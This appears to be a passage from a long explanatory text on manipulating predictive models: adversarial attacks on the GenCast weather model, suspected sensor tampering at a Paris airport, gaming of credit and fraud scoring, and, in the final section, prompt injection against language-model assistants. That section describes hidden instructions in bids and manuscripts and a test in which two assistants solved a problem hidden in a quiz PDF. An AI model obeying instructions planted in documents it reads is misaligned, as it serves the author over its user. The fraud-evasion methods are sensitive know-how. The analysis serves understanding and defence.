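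The attacker has full access to the model and alters both input states. To make it forecast a gale in London, for example, the attacker chooses changes that raise the lowest predicted wind speed among all the grid points between 51 and 52 degrees north and within one degree of the Greenwich meridian. For each variable, the changes must average zero over the globe, and their standard deviation must not exceed a budget ε.

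The tests covered 100 places, drawn at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, with a random date in 2022 for each. The data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that GenCast was also trained on. Each weather state was a one-degree grid with 65,160 points and more than five million values. The attack altered the data two days before the target time, and the forecast was the median of five GenCast runs.

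Imgrund and colleagues defined "extreme" by finding the largest departure from normal at each place in each year and taking the 99th percentile of these yearly maximums, which is roughly a once-in-a-century event. They then averaged the result over all grid points, so the threshold is the same everywhere, although temperatures vary much more in some places than in others.

| Variable | Noise needed for a false extreme | Average increase at the 0.25% limit |
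|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | About 0.08% | 30.7 m/s (111 km/h) |
| Temperature | About 0.08% | 24.6°C |
| Rain over 12 hours | Under 0.05% | 221 mm |

Two older attacks on diffusion models did far worse. Only one reached any of the thresholds within the limit, and only for temperature. Places further from the equator needed somewhat more noise, but still less than 0.25%.

The increases at the limit are larger than most attackers would want. Adding 24.6°C to a spring day of 15°C gives almost 40°C, which any forecaster would question. A believable false warning requires less tampering, which is also easier to hide.

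### What the percentages measure

According to the paper's abstract, the attack changes "less than 0.1% of the measurements", comparable to tampering with one satellite. In the experiments, however, the attack was allowed to alter every value at every grid point, more than ten million across the two states, rather than leaving 99.9% of the data untouched. The percentages in the evaluation measure the strength of the added noise relative to the background error, which Imgrund and colleagues estimated from how far GenCast's 12-hour forecasts miss the next assimilated state. If that error is typically 1°C, a limit of 0.25% allows changes with a standard deviation of 0.0025°C.

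Imgrund and colleagues used a single satellite's share of the error only to choose the limit, and did not alter the data of any particular satellite. With about a hundred satellites in use, one accounts for about 1% of the total observation error on average. The team set the limit at a quarter of that to be cautious.

As with the meter readings, the attacker's advantage over random errors grows with the square root of the number of inputs, which helps explain how so little noise can change the forecast so much. For ten million values, the advantage is about 3,200 times, so noise 400 times weaker than the ordinary errors could move the forecast up to eight times as far as those errors do. The limit on the noise applies to the globe as a whole, so the attacker can also concentrate the changes where they matter most. Changes confined to 1% of the grid points can be ten times as strong.

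However, the stated limit may understate the noise. Imgrund and colleagues tested whether a defender who knows the exact normal variance of the data could detect the attack from the extra variance. With just enough noise to create a false extreme, the test flagged 3.07% of the wind attacks, 2.96% of the temperature attacks and 0.20% of the rain attacks. It flagged 46% of the temperature attacks that used the one older method that reached the threshold within the limit.

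That last figure is hard to reconcile with noise of 0.25% of the background error. Such noise raises the total variance by about six parts in a million. With five million values, chance alone moves the measured variance by about six parts in ten thousand, so the test should miss nearly every case. Many individual targets may have needed far more noise than the average. Alternatively, the percentages may give the increase in total variance. In that case, the noise at the limit has a standard deviation of 5% of the background error, or 0.05°C in the example, which is 20 times the stated amount. That is still small compared with ordinary errors, but the difference matters a lot to an attacker who has to produce the noise with a satellite.

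The test also measures only the amount of noise. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that their attack can violate physical relationships, such as those between wind and pressure, and that a detector might check for these violations. Real measurements also deviate slightly from these relationships, so a detector would have to tolerate some inconsistency.

### Hiding a cyclone

To test whether an attack can hide real events, Imgrund and colleagues chose three historical ones and altered the data from two and a half days before each peaked.

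Cyclone Amphan brought heavy rain and widespread flooding to India, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka in May 2020. GenCast predicted the rain correctly from the original data, but after the attack its forecast showed no rain in the target region. The intermediate steps of the forecast also looked plausible, with the storm dropping its rain over the ocean and weakening before it reached land.

An attack on an AI forecast of the 2006 European heat wave targeted only the eastern part of the affected area, but it also removed the extreme temperatures from neighbouring areas. It lowered the forecast temperatures too far, to between 5°C and 10°C around the North Sea. An attacker could avoid this by aiming for a normal temperature instead of the lowest possible one.

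In an AI forecast of 2005's Hurricane Katrina, researchers lowered the predicted wind speed where the storm came ashore near New Orleans and raised it at another point on the coast. The whole predicted track moved to the new location, including the centre of low pressure, which the attack had not targeted directly.

These are three chosen examples, so they show that an attack can hide a storm in the model's output but not how often it would work. A false forecast also would not hide the storm itself. Forecasters could already see Katrina on satellite images by the time of the simulated attack, though the attack could still have misled them about where the storm was going.

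A new forecast comes out every 12 hours, so an attacker who corrupted only one would leave the agency time to correct it. The attacker would have to keep supplying false data until it was too late to evacuate. Imgrund and colleagues accept this, but point out that the lasting effect of false data may help the attacker. Each estimate of the atmosphere's state is based partly on the previous one, so false data from Monday still influence Tuesday's estimate, and the attacker could spread smaller changes over several days.

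### From a satellite to the grid

The experiment's largest gap is that it added the noise directly to the assimilated grid. A real attacker controls measurements, and would have to find false measurements that assimilation turns into the desired pattern.

The earlier example shows roughly how large the errors would need to be. If one instrument among a hundred has a weight of 1% at a grid point, moving the grid value by 0.0025°C means falsifying its measurement by about 0.25°C. Nobody would notice, because the instrument's ordinary error is 2°C. But if the noise really has a standard deviation of 0.05°C, the measurement has to be wrong by about 5°C, and quality control would have a good chance of catching it. Concentrating the noise near the storm would require still larger errors there.

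The pattern of the changes is a problem for an attacker, as well as their size. The attack sets about 80 values at each grid point, including wind, temperature and humidity at many heights. Many satellite instruments measure radiation from the atmosphere rather than these values directly, and an attacker who alters one satellite's data can't set them all independently. Assimilation also spreads each measurement over neighbouring points and links the variables to each other, which would probably smooth away part of a finely tuned pattern. Some of the attack might survive, but the experiment can't show how much.

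The attacker also has to choose the false data before knowing the true state of the atmosphere. Imgrund and colleagues suggest using GenCast to predict that state from earlier ones, although their algorithm as printed takes the true states as input. A predicted state typically differs from the true one by at least the background error, which is 400 times the stated noise limit. A separate experiment is needed to test whether a pattern designed for the predicted state still works on the true one.

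They defend their setup by arguing that the noise limit is conservative and that their simulated defender is far stronger than a real one. Those are fair points about the amount of noise, but the question about its pattern remains open.

This obstacle may not last, because ECMWF is exploring AI models that forecast directly from observations, with no assimilation step, and other groups are building assimilation into the neural network. An attacker could then compute the gradient for each individual measurement. Even conventional assimilation gives an attacker some help, because it often relies on adjoint models, which work backwards from a result to calculate how sensitive it is to each input. Mahendran and colleagues explain that these models have long been a mainstay of weather forecasting. A government that runs its own forecasting centre would have the software and people who understand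 it.

Keeping the model secret would make the attack much harder. A black-box attacker who needs 1,000 queries, a low number for such attacks, would have to wait 500 days if the model made one forecast every 12 hours. Extraction would also be slow, since outsiders can't choose the weather that goes into the model. But meteorologists have good reason to value open publication, which lets other researchers find errors and build on the models.

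Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying large-scale use of AI weather models unless the data sources can be fully trusted. That is a drastic conclusion to draw from an experiment that skipped assimilation, especially as the models also give better warnings of real storms. Mahendran and colleagues are less alarmed, as they know of no such attack outside theoretical settings. They note that most attacks would require a breach of the satellite, its transmissions or a control centre, although a state might tamper with its own satellites without one. Passing falsified data from one satellite through a working assimilation system and measuring the effect on the output would be a more useful next step than delay.

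### Cyclone tracks and physics-based models

Forecasters usually find a cyclone's track by running a separate detection program on the predicted weather. The program applies rules to the data and provides no gradient, so an attacker can't directly calculate which changes to the input would alter the track. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, 2025) describes Cyc-Attack, which trains a neural network to imitate the detector and computes gradients through the imitation. The attack makes subtle changes to the AI model's forecasts so that the detector reports a false track.

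Altering a finished forecast requires access to the forecasting centre's systems, and an intruder with that access has simpler options. The final stage of Cyc-Attack is more relevant to outsiders. It uses the altered forecasts to train another model that produces altered inputs.

Froelich and Engelke (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, attacked GraphCast on a quarter-degree grid, which has about 16 times as many points as the grid in the GenCast tests. Standard attacks controlled the cyclone tracks effectively, but temperature, pressure patterns and wind changed less sharply from place to place in the resulting storms than in a real cyclone. AI models already tend to blur such details, and the attacks made the blurring worse. The study is a conference abstract without detailed figures and concerns a different model from GenCast, but it suggests that an expert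 or a physical consistency check might recognise some false storms that a test of variance would miss.

Froelich and Engelke were more interested in using the same gradients for science, by finding out what small difference in the weather a few days earlier would have made an extreme event even worse. They cite Whittaker and Di Luca, who used this method to construct more extreme versions of a heat wave. Planners can use such scenarios to prepare for events that are possible but missing from the historical record. These scenarios have to be physically realistic, whereas a saboteur's fake storm only has to convince the people who read the forecast.

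Weather is sensitive to small changes, so a model that responds strongly to one isn't necessarily flawed. Researchers could check by running the altered data through a physics-based model, which simulates the atmosphere from equations for air, heat and moisture. If that model also predicted the storm, the attacker would have found a real instability in the atmosphere. Otherwise, the attacker would have found a weakness in GenCast, the only model that Imgrund and colleagues attacked. Mahendran and colleagues warn that defending a model by training it to ignore small changes could make its ordinary forecasts worse, since a small change sometimes decides whether a storm forms.

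An attacker could in principle find damaging changes for physics-based models too, though attacking a neural network is certainly easier. Mahendran and colleagues judge that the cost and time make attacks on physics-based models unfeasible. They may be too confident, because adjoint models provide gradients for conventional forecasts. But those gradients are linear approximations and become less reliable for larger changes and longer forecasts.

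An agency that runs both AI and physics-based models can check one forecast against the other. Attacks often weaken when transferred to another model, so one designed for GenCast might leave the physics-based forecast almost unchanged. Imgrund and colleagues consider this check inadequate, because an agency that consults the second model only when the first predicts extreme weather would miss a hidden storm. Comparing the two every time would address that problem. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that AI models sometimes predict extreme events earlier and more accurately than conventional ones, so a disagreement doesn't show which forecast is wrong, let alone whether anyone has tampered with the data.

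### A warm evening at Charles de Gaulle airport

In April 2026, someone may have used a hairdryer to manipulate weather data for money. The data came from a temperature sensor that Météo-France, the national weather service, runs at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris. Polymarket, a US platform where people bet on future events, used the sensor's highest reading each day to settle bets on the weather in Paris.

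On the evening of 6 April, the recorded temperature rose from 17.8°C to 21.1°C by 7 pm, according to half-hourly figures in Antena 3's *Anchetă în Franța*, which draws on The New York Times. On 15 April, it rose from 16.1°C at 9 pm to 22.2°C at 9:30 pm and was back at 16.1°C half an hour later. Each jump set the maximum for the day. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Polymarket* (2026) reports that no neighbouring station recorded a similar jump.

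Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) gives more detailed data for the second evening, showing a temperature rise of 5°C in 12 minutes and a sudden fall in humidity. A heater would cause both changes, because warming air without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity. Two meteorologists told French media that the jumps were hard to explain by natural causes.

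The bets were unusual too. Traders put about $1.4 million into the Paris temperature contracts for the two days, and each day's total was more than double the typical amount for April. On 15 April, the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C in the afternoon and was falling, so a bet that the day's high would not be 18°C looked almost certain to lose and cost very little. One trader made more than $21,000 on it. In an analysis cited by ΤΑ ΝΕΑ, the firm Bubblemaps put one trader's return at 180 times the stake. If this was the same bet, the stake was around $120. Reports of the winnings on 6 April range from $14,000 to $16,500.

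The sensor would not have been hard to reach. Clubic's *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) reports that it stood beside a public road, behind a one-metre fence, with no camera on it. A small padlock was added to the sensor's shelter after the suspicions became public.

Météo-France inspected the station and filed a criminal complaint for interfering with an automated data-processing system, an offence punishable by up to seven years in prison and a €300,000 fine. But the hairdryer explanation is a guess from an online forum of weather enthusiasts, and *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reported that the cause was unconfirmed. Clubic knew of no arrest as of 25 April.

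In July, the French gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket. Open's *Stangata su Polymarket, anche la Francia blocca la piattaforma di scommesse* (2026) lists the Paris prosecutors' inquiry into the sensor among the reasons, but describes the tampering as a strong suspicion. The Straits Times' *France blocks access to betting site Polymarket* states as fact that the probe "was hacked". The published evidence points to local heating, not a computer intrusion, and no court has established who was responsible.

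The bets in this case depended directly on one thermometer's reading, so whoever heated it, if anyone did, did not need gradients or a forecast. The GenCast attack makes tiny changes to millions of values, whereas here one value was wrong by several degrees. Data assimilation handles such an error well. A comparison with neighbouring stations would probably get the reading rejected, and even if it were accepted with a weight of 1%, it would move the grid value by only about 0.05°C.

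Other users of the sensor have less protection. Pilots and air traffic controllers rely on the airport's readings for take-off calculations, and crews use them to decide whether to de-ice an aircraft. Ruben Hallali, one of the meteorologists who alerted Météo-France, was monitoring the station because his company certifies parametric insurance. This type of insurance pays out when a measurement passes an agreed value, without proof of loss. A policyholder could have the same motive as a gambler to warm a thermometer, and possibly much more money at stake.

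Polymarket switched its Paris bets to the sensor at Le Bourget airport on 19 April and, according to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ, did not reverse the payouts. The bets still depend on a single station. If they used the median of several stations, a cheat would have to heat most of the sensors on the same evening.

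## What happens when people adapt to a model that scores them?

Anyone who warmed the airport thermometer would have had to reach a sensor beside a road. People who apply for loans or aid, or who send payments, can influence a model's output more easily because they supply much of its input themselves. Some lie, and others change their behaviour until a truthful record earns a better score.

### What an applicant can change

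The attacks on forecasts changed each reading by at most a small ε. That kind of limit makes little sense for a loan form. An applicant can't add 0.3 to the number of missed payments, and can't change the number at all if a credit bureau supplies it. But the applicant can easily switch the purpose of the loan from "car" to "furniture", even though that is as large a change as the field allows.

Fields also depend on each other. Someone who asks for a larger loan at the same rate and over the same term must report a larger monthly instalment, or the lender's software may reject the form before it reaches the model. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on fraud detectors, lists fields that can't change, permitted values, relations between fields and general consistency among the constraints that a realistic attack has to respect. The attacker's problem is then

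minimise cost(x, x′), where x′ is a valid record and risk(x′) is below the lender's threshold

Here x is the original record and x′ the altered one. The cost can include money, effort and the chance that an investigator notices.

Many lenders and fraud teams use large collections of decision trees. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) cites successful attacks on these models, even though their output changes in jumps and an attacker can't follow a gradient. Some attacks need only the model's answers. The attacker starts with a record that the model accepts and changes it step by step towards the fraudulent one, making sure the model still accepts it.

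### Getting a bad loan approved

In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) adapted three attacks from image recognition to the German Credit data, a public set of 1,000 loan applications with 20 entries each. They trained a tree-based model to flag risky applications, then tried to get 82 applications it had correctly flagged approved. The attacks could not change the applicant's age, credit history, guarantors, or sex and marital status.

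With its default settings, the attack software got none of the 82 applications past the model, because it assumed that the model flags an application when its risk score exceeds 0.5. The actual threshold was 0.192, so the attacks stopped too early. With the correct threshold, each of the three attacks got all 82 applications past the model.

Many of the altered records were impossible. In one attack, 87% of the values were invalid, such as a number between 0 and 1 in a yes/no field. Cartella and colleagues corrected each value to a permitted one, and the attack's success rate stayed at 100%. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) also reports that keeping records valid adds little to the time an attack takes.

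A human may also review the application, so the attacker prefers not to change entries that reviewers usually check, such as the amount and purpose of the loan. Cartella and colleagues designed their attacks to penalize changes to those entries more heavily. In one attack, this reduced the number of changed entries that a reviewer would check from 592 to 214, or from about seven per application to fewer than three.

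One application needed only one change. Switching the applicant's current account from a balance below 200 marks to "no account" lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. This result depends on the researchers' decision to let applicants edit that field, but a bank that holds the account would know about it. Their corrections also don't enforce links between most fields, so the 100% figure describes a lender that verifies very little.

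Cartella and colleagues, who worked at Sony, also tested an unnamed fraud detection system in commercial use. They built a substitute model, used it to alter 44 fraudulent transactions and submitted these to the real system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted six (13.6%) without a human check. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 27%. The researchers assumed that the attacker had the training data, which an outsider would rarely have. Still, about one success in seven may be enough for a thief with hundreds of stolen cards, if the failures don't lead the bank to block the rest.

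Researchers have since built shared tests for attacks on models that use tabular data, including *TabAttackBench* (2025). *FraudBench* examines how conclusions about a model's robustness change with the test protocol. An attack's success rate therefore means little without a list of the fields the attacker could change.

### Deceiving a trading program

An attacker has to reach a trading program's market data, because the program has no form to fill in. Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, studied programs that receive minute-by-minute prices from a broker and predict whether a stock will rise or fall over the next five minutes. The attacker is either a dishonest broker or someone who has broken into the data feed.

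Prices move too fast for an attacker to calculate a new change for each moment, so Nehemya and colleagues calculated one fixed pattern of changes in advance, using 120 samples from three days in January 2018. They added it to data from the next six weeks, aiming to make the program predict a rise every time. The pattern changed prices by about 0.02%, or less than four cents for a stock worth $141.

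Across five stocks and three neural networks, the attacked programs predicted a rise more than 92% of the time on average. This is less dramatic than it sounds, since prices really did rise in half of the test samples. In a second test on 15 stocks, the attack changed roughly 40% to 44% of the predictions, and random noise of the same size changed 16% to 18%. (The paper describes these as shares of samples misclassified, but the programs were wrong about a third of the time without any attack, so the figures must count changed predictions.)

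A few cents of random noise reversed one in six of the program's predictions, so the program is fragile even if nobody attacks it. Nehemya and colleagues conclude that random noise has no major effect, because it changed the share of "rise" predictions by no more than two percentage points. But that share changed so little because the reversals in the two directions mostly cancelled out.

A pattern designed on one network worked 93% to 95% of the time on the other two. All three used the same training data and the same code to prepare it, so an attack would probably work less well on a rival firm's program. The study also measured predictions, not profits. A trader could detect the tampering by comparing prices from two brokers. Nehemya and colleagues note that this costs money and that untampered feeds also differ slightly in timing, so some traders may prefer to take the risk.

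Someone without access to the feed can place real orders to influence other traders' programs. Nehemya and colleagues describe earlier work by Goldblum and colleagues that took this approach, and consider the approach limited to stocks with little trading, because otherwise the list of open orders changes before the attacker has finished. Such an attack changes the market itself and leaves the market data accurate.

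### The price of climbing to the cut-off

People who are scored can also change the facts behind an accurate record. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) call this gaming, which means using methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" to gain an unintended advantage. In their example, a school admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success at school. Parents who find out can fill an attic with cheap books that nobody will read.

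Hardt and colleagues describe gaming as a contest with two moves. The school or lender first publishes its rule. Each person then moves from their original record x to the x′ that maximises

benefit(x′) − cost(x, x′)

Suppose a loan is worth 100 to an applicant, each extra point on the credit score costs 2, and the lender approves scores of 580 and above. An applicant at 540 can pay 80 to reach 580 and still be 20 better off. An applicant at 520 would have to pay 120, so has no reason to. Everyone who starts above 530 therefore gets a loan, although the lender wanted only those who started at 580 or more.

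The lender can anticipate this and raise the cut-off by 50 points, to 630:

| Original score | With cut-off 580 | With cut-off 630 |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | Declined | Declined |
| 540 | Pays 80, approved | Declined (would cost 180) |
| 590 | Approved | Pays 80, approved |
| 640 | Approved | Approved |

Now only applicants who deserve a loan find it worthwhile to raise their scores to the cut-off. (For someone at exactly 580, doing so costs as much as the loan is worth, so the lender would set the cut-off slightly lower to keep them.) But people between 580 and 630, who already qualified, have to pay for points that give the lender no new information. If 1,000 of them are spread evenly over that range, they pay 50 each on average, or 50,000 in total. The lender has the same borrowers as it would if nobody had gamed the score.

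This solution works only because every applicant needs the same effort to gain a point. Suppose one applicant has a good adviser and needs 1 unit of effort per point, while another has little spare time and needs 4. With the cut-off at 630, the first can climb from 540 with 90 units of effort and get a loan. The second, at 600, is the better borrower but would need 120 units and gives up. No single cut-off can sort these two correctly. Gaming can also help the lender if good borrowers can raise their scores with less effort than bad ones, because making the effort is then a sign of quality.

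With many features, the best rule is hard to compute. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for cases like the books, where the cost of a move depends on a price for each state. For general costs, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a similar result for finding a rule that is only locally best, meaning that no small change would improve it. These hardness results concern the worst case, and a lender with one score and one cut-off can try every cut-off.

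Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It classified them more accurately than a standard model, even when spammers gamed it only a little and the assumed difficulty of gaming it was partly wrong.

### Gaming, fraud and improvement

To tell gaming from other responses, a lender can ask whether the new record is true and whether the change makes repayment more likely.

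| What the applicant does | Is the record true? | Is repayment more likely? | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a higher salary | No | No | Fraud |
| Borrows from a friend to show a high balance on the day of the check | Yes | No | Gaming |
| Pays off an old debt | Yes | Yes | Improvement |

A lender can fight fraud by checking documents. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) says that research on gaming has overlooked the risk of an audit. In the loan example, suppose applicants gain points through false statements, and the lender audits one application in ten and fines anyone caught 500. That adds an expected cost of 50, so lying is worthwhile only for applicants within 25 points of the cut-off instead of 50. But an audit won't catch the borrowed balance, because the money was really there. The lender would have to use a measure that is harder to manipulate, such as the average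 balance over a year.

A lender doesn't need to defend against real improvement and should want more of it, but it can be hard to recognise. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was one of the five main reasons people gave for saving in digital accounts. People who keep the savings are probably safer borrowers, while those who withdraw the money once the loan arrives have gamed the score.

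Governments face the same problem when they decide who is poor enough for aid. Incomes are hard to observe in many countries, so officials often use visible signs of wealth instead. In Indonesia, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula for a welfare programme, and the manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Björkegren and colleagues cite both cases. Much of this was probably fraud, but in Colombia there were also anecdotes of people moving or hiding assets, and even borrowing and lending children.

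### Paying Kenyans to game an app

Björkegren and colleagues tested in Kenya whether a model can allow for gaming in advance. Lenders there use apps that calculate credit scores from phone use, and an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding around the time of the study. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to install an app that recorded phone use, such as the number and timing of calls, and paid them according to what the app inferred about them.

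In the first weeks of the experiment, nobody had a reason to change their behaviour. The researchers compared phone use in those weeks with a survey of each person's income and other characteristics. They then paid randomly chosen people to change one behaviour, for example 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent. This showed which behaviours are easy to change. Participants increased outgoing texts much more readily than calls, and found it harder to affect incoming messages than outgoing ones.

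They assumed that changing a behaviour by d units costs ½αd², where α measures how difficult that behaviour is to change. If the rule pays w for each unit, a person continues until the next unit costs as much as it earns:

αd = w, so d = w / α

Under an ordinary model of income, people earned 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and lost 0.395 cents for each outgoing text, because people with higher incomes called more and texted less. The estimated α was 0.591 for calls and 0.035 for texts. The formula predicts that a typical person who knows this rule will make about one more call a week and send 11 fewer texts.

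Björkegren and colleagues fitted their model to x + w/α, the behaviour they expected once people knew the weights, instead of the original behaviour x that an ordinary model is fitted to. Because people can easily change how many texts they send, the model reduced the deduction for each outgoing text to 0.107 cents.

In the final stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it predicted, for example, that they were high earners. Other challenges rewarded signs of intelligence or heavy phone use. Participants were randomly assigned to the ordinary or the adjusted model, and some could see the exact rule and use a calculator to try out different behaviour. The table gives the typical payment error, in dollars, across all three challenges.

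| | Ordinary model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Reward, rule hidden | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Reward, rule disclosed | 4.93 | 4.31 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Replacing the hidden ordinary rule with a disclosed adjusted rule raised the error by only 8%. When people knew which rule was in use, the adjusted rule's error was 13% lower than the ordinary rule's.

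The gap of 0.62 between the two figures for disclosed rules could easily be chance, since their standard errors are about 0.5 and 0.4. Most of the gap comes from the phone-use challenge, where the error fell from 5.76 to 4.01. For income, it fell only from 3.87 to 3.66. Phone behaviour explained only about 2% of the variation in income, so neither model was much use for finding high earners. The adjusted model did slightly better even when the rule was hidden, perhaps just because its weights were smaller.

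The evidence that people respond to payment is stronger, at least for simple tasks such as sending more texts. The figures here come from the April 2020 version of the paper, which Björkegren and colleagues have since revised as *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) and *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

### When retraining chases its own effects

Companies often respond to gaming by keeping the rule secret and periodically retraining the model. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this retraining with three behaviours, one of them very easy to change. They chose the settings to show how standard methods can fail. An ordinary model's squared error rose from 0.27 to 3,961 after people responded to it.

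Retraining on the gamed data removed almost all the weight from the easy behaviour, and the error fell to 626. People then had little reason to change that behaviour, so it became informative again. The next model gave it a large weight, people gamed it again, and the error rose to 4,332. The model was still alternating this way after 1,000 rounds.

Retraining on all past data worked much better. The error was 8.4 after two rounds and 2.1 after 100, compared with 1.9 for a model designed from the start to account for gaming. But a lender may have to wait a year or more to find out who repays, so it can't go through 100 rounds.

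Gaming is one example of performative prediction, in which a prediction influences the outcome it is meant to predict (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020, *Performative Prediction*). This can also happen when nobody games the model. If a bank expects many defaults, it charges more interest, and the higher payments cause some borrowers to default.

Write D(θ) for the distribution of the data once a model with parameters θ is in use. A model θ* is performatively stable if

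θ* is the θ that minimises E[loss(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ*)

In other words, retraining on the data that the model itself has brought about gives the same model again. Suppose the bank's forecast affects defaults as follows:

actual default rate = 4% + 0.5 × forecast default rate

A forecast of 4% leads to a default rate of 6%. The bank retrains and forecasts 6%, which leads to a rate of 7%. Further retraining moves the rate to 7.5% and then gradually towards 8%. At 8%, the forecast is correct and retraining changes nothing. If the multiplier were 1.5 instead of 0.5, the rate would go from 4% to 10% to 19% and keep rising. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which retraining converges. Roughly, the data must not change too much when the model changes.

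*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of standard learning algorithms can reach stability under much weaker conditions. These algorithms update continually and keep their total loss close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

However, a stable model may still do harm. At the stable point in the example, the 8% forecast is accurate, but half the defaults happen only because the bank expected them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) distinguishes stability from performative optimality, which means having the lowest expected loss after people respond.

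This second standard can also produce odd results. If a default counts as 1, a repayment counts as 0, and error is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, the stable forecast of 8% has an average error of 0.074. A forecast of 0% would be wrong, because 4% of borrowers would still default, but its average error is 0.040. The error is lower because this forecast prevents some defaults, which are harder to predict than repayments. Judging a performative model by its error alone may therefore favour it because it changes people's behaviour.

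Markets can be performative as well. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites research by MacKenzie and Millo on the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options, which "made itself true" by changing how traders behaved. The paper argues that institutions should keep monitoring and correcting a model's effects rather than treat a stable point as the goal. That seems sensible for lenders, since interest rates, rival lenders and borrowers' circumstances will change before a model settles.

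### Secrecy and the right to an explanation

Credit scoring firms often cite gaming as a reason to keep their rules secret. Secrecy makes gaming harder. Kenyan participants who had to act like high earners without knowing the rule made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. These changes were small enough to be due to chance.

But a secret rule can leak, or outsiders can reconstruct it by model extraction. Extraction is easier for a broker than for a family applying once, so secrecy may favor people who can pay for advice. Secrecy also prevents honest applicants from finding out how to improve. For example, someone who knows that missed payments count heavily can set up an automatic payment.

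European law limits secrecy too. Articles 13 to 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them. That wording doesn't clearly require a lender to publish every weight in its model. Listing the main reasons for a refusal reveals less than the weights would to someone who wants to game the model, but a lender that gives reasons to thousands of people should still expect them to share what they learn about the model with each other.

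Lenders can use the Kenyan study's method to estimate the effect of disclosing a rule before they commit to it. They would pay volunteers to change a wide range of behaviours, without revealing which ones the model uses, and use the results to calculate how the disclosed rule would perform. Asking experts is cheaper. Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 177 people, including academics and research staff. The respondents' predictions of how hard each behaviour was to change had a correlation of 0.75 with the experimental measurements, though they thought gaming would be easier than it was.

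The case for disclosure is strongest when a rule relies on things that are hard to fake or worth encouraging, such as a long record of on-time payments. Telling a fraudster which entry triggered an alert makes the next attempt easier, so the case is weakest in fraud detection. A lender that uses one model both to assess borrowers and to detect fraud can't easily explain its credit decisions without helping fraudsters, and would do better to use separate models.

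## What changes when the adviser is a language model?

A language model accepts any text, whereas a loan form rejects a sentence typed into the income field. Analysts and officials can therefore use a model to summarise evidence, rank suppliers or review papers. However, the people who write the documents it reads gain a new way to influence the result, because they can include instructions to the model in the text.

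### Commands and evidence in one stream

Suppose a procurement officer asks an assistant to rank five bids. The assistant's software joins the developer's standing instructions, the officer's request and the five bids into one text. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, points out that the model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, with nothing inside it to mark which part is the developer's orders. The model then builds its answer by repeatedly estimating

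P(next token | developer's instructions, request, bid 1, …, bid 5, answer so far)

Any word to the right of the bar can change the estimate. If the fourth bid contains an instruction to put that supplier first, the model has to infer from context that the instruction is part of the evidence and not the officer's request. Prompt injection is an attack that relies on the model getting this wrong.

Rijo's description is slightly exaggerated, because developers usually insert markers between the parts and train their models to give priority to text from the developer and the user. But a model learns this priority from examples, so it is only a tendency and can fail on an unfamiliar document. A well-written database program, by contrast, never treats a customer's name as a command, however strange the name is.

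The officer may not notice the sentence. Assistants often work from text that software has extracted from a file, so white letters on a white page reach the model like any others. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) demonstrated this with an algebra quiz. Two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, had to prepare worked answers, and one version of the quiz PDF contained an extra problem that was invisible on the page. Both assistants solved it, although they had noticed something odd about the document. One quiz can't show how often this happens. An extra problem also fits fairly naturally in a quiz, so solving it was more reasonable than obeying a bidder's hidden instruction would be.

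Attackers can also influence an assistant without putting a command in the document it is working on:

| Attack | What the attacker plants | When it affects an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A command in a document, email or web page | When the model processes that text |
| Poisoned retrieval | False claims on pages where the assistant searches | When a question leads the search to those pages |
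| Poisoned memory | A false fact or preference in the notes an assistant keeps about its user | In later conversations, until somebody deletes the note |

None of these requires anyone to train a model on the planted text, unlike the attack with 250 poisoned documents.

### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions for AI reviewers in manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv. According to Walsh's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (2026), the researchers came from 14 institutions in eight countries. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) describes a phrase search that found 18 such manuscripts, one more than Nikkei Asia had found. The instructions ranged from a simple demand for a positive review to a detailed framework for evaluating the paper.

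The true number is probably higher. A search like this finds only the wording the searcher thinks of, and authors can add an instruction to the version they submit for review and remove it before they publish.

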